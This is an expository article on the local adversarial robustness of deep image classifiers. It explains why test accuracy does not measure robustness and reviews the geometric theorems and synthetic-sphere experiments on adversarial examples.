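# Local adversarial robustness of deep classifiers and why test accuracy does not measure it

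## Accuracy and local robustness defined

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as a digit from 0 to 9 for a scanned numeral. Deep classifiers compute this function with many-layered neural networks trained on labelled examples. Their developers mostly report held-out accuracy, which is the share of samples the classifier labels correctly when those samples come from the data distribution but were kept out of training. A classifier is locally robust at a given input if it assigns the correct label everywhere in a stated neighbourhood of that input. Image classifiers with ordinary training usually have very high held-out accuracy and almost no local robustness.

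The modern study of the problem began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a numerical optimiser to look for the smallest change to a correctly classified image's pixels that would change its label. For every sample they tried, on networks for handwritten digits, photographs and video frames, they found a misclassified image that a person could hardly tell from the original. They named such images adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the slow optimisation with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. It changes every pixel's value by the same small amount, up or down, in whichever direction raises the network's loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce). After one such step, a digit classifier of a type that has 0.94% test error mislabelled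 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

### The error rate and the nearest error

A classifier gives an input x the label f(x), and the true label is c(x). The error set E contains every input on which the two differ. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) describe E with two numbers in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. The error rate μ(E) is the probability that a random sample from the data distribution falls in E, so held-out accuracy estimates 1 − μ(E). The other number, d(E), is the average distance from a random sample to the nearest point of E. Adversarial examples are puzzling because errors are rare (μ(E) is small), yet most samples have an error nearby (d(E) is small).

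Robustness research more often fixes a perturbation radius ε, which sets the size of the neighbourhood, and asks how many samples have no error within it. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, give the formal version, which they call astuteness and most others call robust accuracy:

robust accuracy at ε = P[ f(x′) = y for every x′ within distance ε of x ],

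where (x, y) is a random sample with its label. The sample itself lies in its own neighbourhood, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

Test accuracy and robust accuracy are both averages over samples. A sample counts towards test accuracy if the classifier is correct at that point, but towards robust accuracy only if the classifier is correct at every point in a region around it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) express the same idea with the loss L in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training minimises the average of L(x, y), while robust training should minimise the average of the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over all allowed perturbations δ.

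Two classifiers can have the same accuracy but very different robustness. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a square of side 1 and all belong to one class. Classifier A errs on one square patch of side 0.1 in a corner. Classifier B errs on 10,000 square patches of side 0.001, one in the middle of each cell of a 100-by-100 grid. The errors cover 1% of the square in each case, so both classifiers have 99% accuracy, and measuring accuracy on ordinary test inputs would not distinguish them. But the average distance to the nearest error is about 0.64 for A and about 0.003 for B. At a radius of 0.01, robust accuracy is 98.8% for A and zero for B, because every point in the square is within 0.0064 of one of B's patches.

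### Distances, radii and true classes

A radius is defined only relative to a measure of distance. The two most common measures for images are the largest-coordinate distance (ℓ∞) and the Euclidean distance (ℓ2). The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many pixels change. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a bound on it limits the total change across all pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues motivate the ℓ∞ distance by the limited precision of cameras and image files. A file with 8 bits per value discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so there is no good reason for a classifier to react to them.

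The two measures permit quite different changes. The usual radius for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or about 0.031, in the largest-coordinate distance. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. A Euclidean radius of that size would also allow a single pixel to change from black to white. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that neither measure is a perfect model of human perception. Researchers use them because they are explicit.

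The neighbourhood must not contain inputs whose true class differs from that of its centre, whichever distance measure is used. If it does, a classifier that gives every input in the neighbourhood the same label will misclassify some of them. Yang and colleagues checked four image datasets by finding the closest pair of training images with different labels in each. In CIFAR-10 that pair is 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the usual radius. In MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, it is 0.737 apart, against a radius of 0.1 in their comparison. Based on these distances, the usual neighbourhoods appear to contain only one class.

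However, the check covers only images already in the collection, and a perturbation can produce new ones. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to change the true class of MNIST digits while staying inside a given radius, and asked people to label the results. At a radius of 0.3, which is less than half the distance between the closest differently labelled digits, people gave a label different from the original to 21% of the images made by an algorithm and 26% of those made by hand. At 0.4, the figure for handmade images was 88%. One classifier had a mathematical guarantee that its label would stay the same throughout the 0.4 neighbourhood for 87% of test digits, but it agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade images inside that radius. The guarantee was correct but not useful, because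 the neighbourhood was large enough to include images whose true class had changed.

An ideal distance would always put inputs of the same true class closer together than inputs of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as the original classification task, because labelling each input by its nearest neighbour under that distance would give a perfect classifier.

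The usual CIFAR-10 radius, 8/255, is also questionable. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the perturbed images that fooled their most robust network at this radius. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. A benchmark that keeps the original labels counts the classifier as wrong on such an image even when a human observer agrees with it. Robust accuracy of 100% at this radius is therefore the wrong target, and small differences between scores near 100% mean little.

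### Three definitions of an adversarial example

So far "error" has meant a wrong label at the perturbed point, but the formula for robust accuracy compares the classifier's output there with the label of the original point, which may not be the correct label for the perturbed one. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three definitions in use, each comparing the output at the perturbed input x′ with something different.

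| Definition | x′ is an adversarial example if | Share of inputs at risk in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | 1/2 |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | 1/2 |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | 0 |

The last column comes from a case that Diochnos and colleagues analyse in general form. Inputs are random bit strings, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ. The true class is 1 when bits 1, 5 and 8 are all 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the classifier has learned exactly this rule, so it makes no errors, and that one bit may be changed. If all three relevant bits are 1 (probability 1/8), flipping any of them changes the output. If exactly one of them is 0 (probability 3/8), flipping that bit also changes the output. The prediction can therefore be changed for half of all inputs, and the corrupted-instance condition gives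 the same half because the classifier is always right on the original inputs. But each of these flips also changes the true class, so the new prediction is correct too, and only the error-region definition counts no failures.

The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the true class is 1 only when 10 particular bits are all 1, while the classifier outputs 1 only when those 10 bits and 90 others are all 1. The classifier then almost always outputs 0 and is right about 99.9% of the time. Changing its output takes about 50 bit flips on average, so it is highly robust by the other two definitions. But flipping the zeros among the 10 bits that matter, about five on average, changes the true class while the output stays at 0, so the classifier is ten times more fragile by the error-region definition.

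The three definitions coincide if the classifier is correct on the original input and small perturbations leave the true class unchanged. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition truth proximity. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) argue that both conditions nearly hold for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, so the choice of definition hardly matters in practice. That seems right for classifiers with ordinary training. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, earlier attacks on such networks fooled people only when they had limited time to look. The argument is less safe for networks trained to be robust, because the perturbations that fool those networks more often change what people see.

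Experimenters usually have no labels for the perturbed points, so they cannot measure the error-region condition directly, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out. Benchmarks therefore use the original image's label and rely on the radius being small enough for that label to remain correct.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Statements about the errors of a classifier tend to slide between three claims:

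- an error exists somewhere in the data distribution;
- an error lies near a typical sample;
- a random point near a typical sample is an error.

Classifier A in the toy square satisfies only the claim that errors exist. Classifier B also has an error near every sample, but only about one in a hundred random points nearby would land in a speck. An error near a typical sample may lie outside the data distribution. For example, it may be an image that no camera would produce, in which case μ(E) could be zero even though d(E) is tiny. If the process that generates the data could have produced the failing input, that input is an in-distribution adversarial example, which is a stronger finding.

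Szegedy and colleagues measured the gap between a nearby error and a random nearby error. They trained three small networks on handwritten digits, each with a test error of about 2%. Perturbations tailored to each network, with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel, raised its error to 100%. Random noise of the same size left the three networks at 2.2%, 2.6% and 2.4%. A developer who tested only with noise would have concluded that these networks were stable. (The probability that a random perturbation leaves the label correct has its own name, probabilistic robustness.)

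Goodfellow and colleagues explain the gap with a linear score, a weighted sum of n pixel values. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the effects add up and the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical shift is only ε·m·√n. A digit image has 784 pixels, so the chosen perturbation shifts the score about 28 times as far as random noise of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply, and the success of their one-step method is decent evidence for that.

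Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the failures might have extremely low probability and yet be "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies near virtually every test case. This can't be literally true, because a dense set comes arbitrarily close to every point. A network's scores vary continuously, so any image it classifies correctly and without a tie is surrounded by a small region in which the label doesn't change. d(E) and robust accuracy measure how large that region is and for what share of samples.

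### What a test set can establish

A classifier that makes no errors on n independent samples from the data distribution may still have a nonzero error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So with 95% confidence the error rate is below about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule is regularly used in medicine, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators require it for side effects that no trial participant had. At the same confidence level, a perfect score on 10,000 test images shows only that the error rate is below about 0.03%.

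The bound also applies only to the error rate μ(E), not to the distance from a point to the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier on points from two concentric spheres and saw no errors in 20 million samples, which puts the error rate below about 1.5 in 10 million. A search still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the sphere of radius 1.

In principle, a test set could measure robust accuracy if we drew samples as before and recorded whether each sample's neighbourhood contains an error. But an image's neighbourhood has far too many points to check them all, and Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

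The standard substitute is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point in the allowed neighbourhood of an image x with label y, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. It then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range, a step called projection. In symbols, x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign ∇L(x_t, y)), where Π is the projection. These steps repeat, and the whole search can be restarted from other random points. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, use 10 steps of 2/255 during training and 40 steps to compare trained models, both at a radius of 8/255. The fast gradient sign method is PGD with a single step from x itself and α = ε. If PGD finds a wrong label, the sample is not robust, provided the true class has not changed.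 But PGD can miss errors, so the share of samples that survive the search is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof of robustness for each sample counted, and the share of samples with such a proof is the certified accuracy.

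## What mathematical results say about error rates and nearby errors

In the toy square, the same 1% of errors could lie far from most samples or close to all of them. But for some high-dimensional data distributions, every classifier with a small error rate has an error near almost every sample. Several theorems prove this, each under a different assumption about the data. Photographs probably don't satisfy these assumptions well enough for the theorems to explain why image classifiers are so fragile.

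### The sphere theorem

Gilmer and colleagues study a classifier that has to tell which of two concentric spheres in n dimensions a point is on. One sphere has radius 1 and the other has radius 1.3. Their theorem concerns the inner sphere, so E here is the part of that sphere that the classifier gets wrong. The theorem limits how large d(E), the average distance to the nearest error, can be for a given μ(E).

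The answer depends on the shape of E, so the proof begins with the shape that is farthest, on average, from a random point on the sphere. Among all sets covering a given share of the sphere, that shape is a cap, which is the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut, like the region around a pole. This follows from a 1977 isoperimetric inequality by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman, which limits how small the surroundings of a set of given size can be. After a suitable rotation, the cap consists of all points whose first coordinate x₁ exceeds some height h.

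The squares of a random point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. When n is large, each coordinate nearly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. A cap that covers a share μ(E) therefore starts at about h = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n, where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q.

The distance from a typical point to the cap is about h − x₁. Since x₁ averages zero, the average distance is about h, and no other error set of the same size does better:

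d(E) ≲ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n.

For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(0.99)/√500 ≈ 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10. Two random points on the same sphere are about 1.4 apart. To double the average distance to the nearest error to about 0.21, the classifier would need an error rate near 1.6 in a million, about 6,000 times lower.

On an ordinary sphere, a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface extends down to a latitude of about 78 degrees, so most points on the sphere are far from it. In 500 dimensions, a 1% cap extends down to a latitude of 6 degrees, and most of the surface lies within a few degrees of the equator, so most points are close to the cap.

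Gilmer and colleagues state the theorem behind this formula only up to a constant factor. Their proof sketch uses a distance estimate larger by a factor of √2, which would give 0.15 instead of 0.10. But when they measured the average distance from a million random points to actual caps, the results closely matched the formula without the √2.

### A ceiling without a floor

The theorem limits how robust a classifier with a given error rate can be, but not how fragile. Suppose the errors on the 500-dimensional sphere form 100 thin bands, each around a different equator, that together cover 1% of the surface. The average distance to the nearest band is about 0.0006, almost 200 times less than for the cap. Both classifiers have 99% accuracy, so high accuracy makes robustness possible on this sphere but doesn't guarantee it.

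The theorem also implies nothing about a classifier that makes no errors. One such classifier here compares the input's length with 1.15, halfway between the two radii. Every sample is 0.15 away from its decision boundary, the surface where the label changes.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a classifier can become much more robust on this dataset only by making fewer errors. This holds for classifiers that, like their trained networks, are already close to the maximum robustness possible at their error rate. A classifier whose errors lie in thin bands could become much more robust at the same error rate if those errors were all in one region.

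Random noise rarely reaches these errors, for the same reason that it barely shifts a linear score. From a typical point, a step of 0.10 straight towards the cap reaches it, while a random step of that length usually changes x₁ by only about 0.005. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) develops a theory of how almost every sampled point can be vulnerable to a tiny adversarial change even though large random perturbations seldom cause an error.

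### Other distributions with the same property

The sphere is one example of concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions in which most points lie close to any set that is not very small. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) shows that this property alone implies that most points lie close to an error, unless the error rate is very small. The proof does not require knowing which error set would keep points farthest from errors.

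The argument applies concentration twice. Suppose that, for any set holding at least half the probability, 99.5% of all points lie within distance b of it. Let E be an error set with probability 1%. If fewer than half of all points lay within b of E, the points farther away would hold more than half the probability, so 99.5% of all points would lie within b of them. That is impossible, because E holds 1% of the probability and lies entirely beyond that distance. So the points within b of E hold at least half the probability, and 99.5% of all points lie within b of those, and therefore within 2b of an error.

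How small b is depends on the distribution. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that when inputs have n independent components, an attacker who changes a number of them proportional to √n can turn a constant error rate into near-certain error. With 10,000 components, √n is 100, or 1% of them. Independence is a strong assumption for images, because neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other. They left open whether real images have the concentration property.

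Diochnos and colleagues calculated the constants for strings of n independent fair bits. The number of ones in such a string has a standard deviation of √n/2, and the error set most favourable to the classifier consists of the strings with unusually many ones. If the classifier errs on 1% of strings, about 1.17√n bit flips are enough to reach an error from half of all strings, and about 2.34√n are enough from 99% of them. For 10,000 bits, that is about 117 and 234 flips. Both figures use the error-region definition. But a typical input in this model is random noise, and Diochnos and colleagues say that such results don't cover the distributions that generate images or voices.

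Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, replaces these specific distributions with a condition on each class, a transportation-cost inequality. Roughly, it requires that shifting the class's distribution a long way also makes it statistically easy to tell from the original. Normal distributions satisfy it, as do even distributions over spheres and other positively curved surfaces. The condition comes with a number σ, which Dohmatob calls the natural noise level of the class. A classifier with error rate e on the class becomes vulnerable at a critical distance of

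σ · √(2 ln(1/e)),

which is about 3σ for e = 1%. At twice that distance, robust accuracy on the class is at most about 1%. The sphere theorem is the special case in which σ is about 1/√n.

The noise level σ can't be smaller than the standard deviation of the class in its most variable direction. On the sphere, all directions vary equally and only slightly, so the ceiling on the average distance to an error is low. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others. To see how this affects the ceiling for MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set by cutting off the 1% of images farthest out in a direction of large variation. The average digit is 6.59 away from this set in Euclidean distance. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. Any theorem based on the error rate alone must also hold for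 the hypothetical set, so it can't explain why the network's average distance is about five times smaller.

Their second hypothetical set of errors cuts across a direction in which the digits hardly vary. It contains only 0.01% of the data, yet the average distance to it is 0.084. The first set contains a hundred times as much of the data but is nearly eighty times as far away on average.

### Images from a smooth generator

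Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make an assumption better suited to images. They suppose that a generator g turns a list of d independent normal variables, the latent variables, into an image g(z). The generator must be smooth: moving z by some distance moves the image by at most L times as much. If no class takes up more than half of the distribution, then for any classifier

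P[ label changes within distance η ] ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L the right-hand side is about 0.83. If the images are scaled so that a typical one is as long as its latent vector, about √d, 2L is a small fraction of that length when d is large and L is moderate. The changed image is also an output of the generator, so the result concerns in-distribution changes. It applies to any change in prediction, not only to errors, so it limits the robustness of even a perfect classifier.

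Fawzi and colleagues compared this upper bound with trained networks. They fitted a generator with 100 latent variables to CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. Their bound implies that for at least a quarter of images, some change of at most 10% of the image's length alters the label. For two ordinarily trained networks, the measured distance was about 0.5% when the changed image had to come from the generator, and about 0.02% when it could be any image. These networks are 17 to 500 times more fragile than the theorem requires.

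Most of that fragility involves images that the generator could not have produced. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this part is avoidable in principle. Any classifier can be modified to find the the generator's closest image to an input and return the original classifier's label for that image. The modified classifier gives the same labels on generated images, and its distance to the nearest label change of any kind is at least half the in-distribution distance. In the two ordinary networks, that distance was between 1/20 and 1/30 of the in-distribution distance.

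The shape of the decision regions also affects robustness. A classifier reaches the ceiling when its boundary is flat in the latent space and the strictest version of the smoothness condition holds. With a flat boundary between two equal classes, only 1.6% of latent points lie within 0.02 of the boundary. If the classes alternate like the squares of a chessboard in 100 dimensions, at least 87% of points lie that close to a boundary.

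The theorem covers every way of labelling images, including the way people do it. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision withstands small perturbations, no smooth generator with very many latent variables can describe natural images.

### The hypercube bound and true class boundaries

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, consider images as points in the unit hypercube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. They need no generator and no errors. Each class has a probability density, and U is its largest value. An even spread over the whole cube has U = 1, and any other distribution has a larger U. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube's volume. A random sample from that class is either misclassified already or has a differently labelled point within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

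1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The exponent printed in the theorem is −2πε². Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the proof gives −πε².)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 99.3%, so almost every sample would be at risk from a perturbation of length 1. Such a perturbation is small compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 55 units long. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each of the 3,072 values by 0.018, or less than 5/255, which is barely visible.

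The result depends heavily on the distance measure. For the largest-coordinate distance, the same formula gives a negative number at ε = 8/255, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues note that this is not a flaw in the proof, because some sets come close to matching the formula. For example, consider a classifier that checks only whether one particular pixel is above 0.5. If images are spread evenly over the cube, changing every pixel by up to 8/255 can alter its output for only about 6% of them.

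The hypercube bound covers perfect classifiers, so for suitable distributions most samples must lie near the true class boundary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) lists this among the proposed explanations of adversarial examples, in which no classifier could be robust because any decision boundary would be close to a large fraction of inputs. But under the error-region definition, crossing a true boundary does not count as a failure. If this explanation were right, the radius would be too large for the task, and people should see the changed images as belonging to a different class. At the usual radii they mostly don't, which fits the wide gaps that Yang and colleagues found between classes.

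The bound is also very sensitive to U. Suppose a class fills a box whose sides are only 0.2% shorter than the cube's. In 3,072 dimensions the box has about 1/470 of the cube's volume, so U is about 470. At ε = 1 the formula then gives a negative number, so the theorem no longer shows that the class is vulnerable, though it still may be.

High dimension by itself doesn't lower the limit on achievable robustness. Shafahi and colleagues prove that if every MNIST digit is enlarged by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier grows by exactly the factor b, as does the length of the image. The dimension rises by a factor of b², but U, the maximum density of an image class, rises fast enough to cancel the effect.

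### When a robust classifier can exist

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) gives a condition on the data that is necessary for a robust classifier to exist, and a stronger condition that is sufficient.

A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized, meaning that nearly all of its probability lies in a region of exponentially small volume. Specifically, if some classifier has a robust error rate of at most δ at Euclidean radius ε, then some class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a region with volume at most C·exp(−nε), where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. This is because a robust sample must lie at least ε inside its class's decision region, and in high dimensions removing a layer of thickness ε from a region removes nearly all of its volume. The term "localized" comes from Malekzadeh Goradel and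 colleagues. Pal and colleagues call such classes "concentrated", which is easily confused with concentration of measure.

For a robust classifier to exist, the classes must be separated as well as localized, because two localized classes could occupy the same tiny region. If each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own region and at most γ within 2ε of the other classes' regions, then some classifier has robust error of at most δ + γ. The main idea is to assign each class all points within ε of its region.

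Pal and colleagues also construct an example on the sphere. Half of the samples belong to a class packed around a pole, at angles spread evenly from 0 to 0.1 radians. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The packed class has unlimited density at the pole, so the density bound gives no guarantee. In 500 dimensions, a classifier could place its boundary 0.5 radians from the pole, which is at least 0.4 radians from every sample of the packed class. The extra errors would be negligible because the ring between 0.1 and 0.5 radians covers less than one part in 10¹⁵⁰ of the sphere.

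These results prove that such a classifier exists, but in general they don't provide a method for finding it. Pal and colleagues stress that these results don't contradict the earlier theorems, which hold for data that are spread out enough, or the separate results on how hard it can be to compute a robust classifier.

### Measuring localization in images

In their June 2026 study, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real image classes are localized. They used three collections: photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, photographs of 30 kinds of food, and images made by ten AI image generators, where the class is the generator. For each class they computed the principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the images vary most, next most and so on. They then enclosed all images of the class in the smallest box aligned with those directions and calculated

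λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

A box with value λ has the same volume as a cube with sides of length e^(−λ), so the unit cube has λ = 0.

A box in n dimensions has zero volume unless there are more than n images, and a 96 × 96 colour image has 27,648 values. The seed collection has 300 images per class, so the team made between 36 and 100 altered copies of each image by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it, until every class had at least 30,000. They measured λ at four resolutions from 32 × 32 to 96 × 96.

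| Collection | Average class, 32 × 32 | Average class, 96 × 96 | Whole collection, 32 × 32 | Whole collection, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| AI-generated images | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

For the seeds, the equivalent cube has sides of 0.45 at the lowest resolution and 0.05 at the highest. Localization increases with resolution in all three collections.

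This is more than enough to make the hypercube bound uninformative about small changes. If a class lies inside its box, U is at least e^(λn), and the bound can give a useful guarantee only if the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds roughly λ/π. For λ = 0.80 that is 0.25, equivalent to changing every value by half its full range, which can turn any image into uniform grey. Successful attacks in the study typically needed a mean squared change between one in ten thousand and one in a million.

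The exact values of λ may be unreliable, because altered copies of 300 photographs are a poor substitute for 30,000 independent ones. The team describes the copies as a numerical device. The box also tends to be too thin when the images barely outnumber the dimensions, as at 96 × 96. But the hypercube bound fails at these perturbation sizes once λ exceeds about 0.0003, and the smallest value for any class was 0.66, a gap too large for any plausible error in the method to close.

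The effect of localization on the other theorems is less clear. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that it violates the assumptions of concentration-based results in general, which seems too broad. The two concentric spheres have no volume, so they are as localized as data can be. They are also clearly separated, so a perfectly robust classifier exists for them at any radius below 0.15. Yet for any classifier with a 1% error rate on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. Localization in the surrounding space removes the hypercube bound, but the sphere theorem depends on how probability is distributed within the data. The MNIST comparison is more relevant evidence about that distribution, and it also suggests a ceiling on robustness well above what ordinary networks achieve.

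Localization also doesn't show that robust image classifiers exist. The study did not test class separation, which it describes as generally intractable for real image distributions. It also found that at higher resolutions, localization increased and attacks became easier. These measurements support Zhao's view that high-dimensional geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

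If the data don't force decision boundaries to be close to the images, training may still put them there. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed that a learned boundary can separate the classes well on the data manifold, the lower-dimensional surface near which the images lie, while lying very close to that surface in the surrounding space, so that a small step off the surface crosses the boundary. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that the boundaries of trained networks lie close to natural inputs within large subspaces, across architectures and datasets. This is consistent with boundary tilting, but it would also be true if every possible boundary had to be close, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

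### Building a robust classifier from an accurate one

Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, show that turning accuracy into robustness also depends on how far apart the classes are. For two classes that don't overlap, let S(t) be the smallest share of samples that must be discarded to leave the classes at least t apart. They prove that the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve at Euclidean radius ε is exactly S(2ε), so a perfectly robust classifier exists if the classes are more than 2ε apart.

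An accurate classifier f can be used to construct a robust one by dividing the space at random into cells of limited diameter. The new classifier gives each input the label that f gives to most samples from the data distribution in the same cell. If the classes are farther apart than the diameter of a cell, each cell contains samples of only one class. The majority label is then wrong only if f is wrong on at least half of the cell's probability, so the error rate at most doubles. An input more than ε from the wall of its cell keeps its label under any perturbation of size ε, because the perturbed input stays in the same cell.

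The difficulty is that in high dimensions most points lie near a wall unless the cells are very large compared with ε. To keep the share of points near a wall to around α, the cells need a diameter of about dε/α, where d is the dimension of the space. The full guarantee, on average over the random divisions, is

robust error at ε ≤ 2·S(dε/α) + 2·(error rate of f) + a term proportional to α.

For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and α = 0.1, the classes would have to be about 30,000 times ε apart, ignoring constants. If the data lie on a well-behaved surface of lower dimension, that dimension replaces d. A 30-dimensional surface would reduce the factor to about 300.

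The construction also requires unlabelled samples from the data distribution, unless f has a special property that makes them unnecessary. With such samples, f only has to label inputs of the kind on which its accuracy was measured. The robustness comes from the distance between the classes and from knowing where the data lie, and a high test score provides neither.

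## Experiments on synthetic data

Nobody can write down the distribution that produces photographs, so it is hard to tell whether a misclassified image could have come from it. With synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the distribution and can draw as many samples as compute allows and calculate the true class of any point. A search can then stay inside the distribution, so any error it finds is an in-distribution adversarial example. Such searches have found errors in networks with near-perfect test accuracy, but how common the errors are, and how close they lie to correctly classified points, depends heavily on the task.

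### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer and colleagues trained networks on the two concentric spheres from their theorem, with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Their main network, which made no errors on 20 million test points, had two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden units. They trained it on 50 million points, using 50 new ones at each of a million steps.

The search for errors used a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after each step of size 0.01. This keeps the point on the data manifold and on its own sphere, so its true class can't change. Stopping at the first error gives an estimate of the distance to the nearest one.

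This method gave an average distance of 0.18 to an error on the inner sphere, where the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. None of the test points was misclassified, and half of them came from the inner sphere, so the error rate there was below about 3 in 10 million. At that rate, the sphere theorem limits the average distance to about 0.22. The network's errors were therefore at least a fifth closer than the theorem requires, but not drastically closer.

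Gilmer and colleagues also plotted the network's decision boundary on two-dimensional slices of the input space. On a random slice, the boundary was nearly a circle midway between the spheres. On a slice containing a direction found by the search, it was badly warped, and the network confidently assigned some points of length greater than 2 to the inner sphere. On a slice spanned by two such directions, the network misclassified the entire outer circle. Random points almost never land on such slices, which is why testing 20 million of them found no errors.

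The pattern held across three types of network. The team trained 60 networks, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, on training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited stream. Whenever a network made enough errors on a million samples for its error rate to be measured, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate.

The results depended on the number of dimensions. With the same training procedure in 10, 20, ..., 90 dimensions, the search eventually found no errors from any of 100 starting points, though it may have missed some. In 100 dimensions, it found errors at an average distance of about 0.7.

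### A network whose errors can be calculated

To see how a network can be so accurate and still have errors nearby, Gilmer and colleagues built one simple enough to analyse exactly. Their quadratic network has a single hidden layer that squares its inputs, and it assigns a point to the outer sphere when

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1,

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the α's depend on the learned weights. The decision boundary is an ellipsoid. At the point of the inner sphere that lies exactly on axis i, the sum equals αᵢ, so the network errs there if αᵢ is greater than 1. At the corresponding point of the outer sphere the sum is 1.69αᵢ, and the network errs if αᵢ is less than 1/1.69, or about 0.59. The network is perfect if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1.

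After training on a fixed set of one million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper reports inconsistent figures, with 325 of 500 coefficients wrong and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰ in the text, but 394 and 10⁻¹¹ in a figure caption. No feasible test set could detect either error rate.

An extreme case shows how this is possible. Suppose 250 coefficients equal 1.2 and the other 250 equal 0.4, all of them wrong. On the inner sphere the squared coordinates add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the coefficients. A random point has about half its weight in each group, so its sum is close to the coefficients' plain average of 0.8, and the network labels it correctly. An error requires three quarters of the weight to fall in the first group, which happens for fewer than one random point in 10¹⁶. But a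 search can find an error by rotating a typical point only 15 degrees, a distance of 0.26, to shift enough weight onto the larger coefficients.

Gilmer and colleagues calculate that in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier that uses only 38% of the coordinates can have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴.

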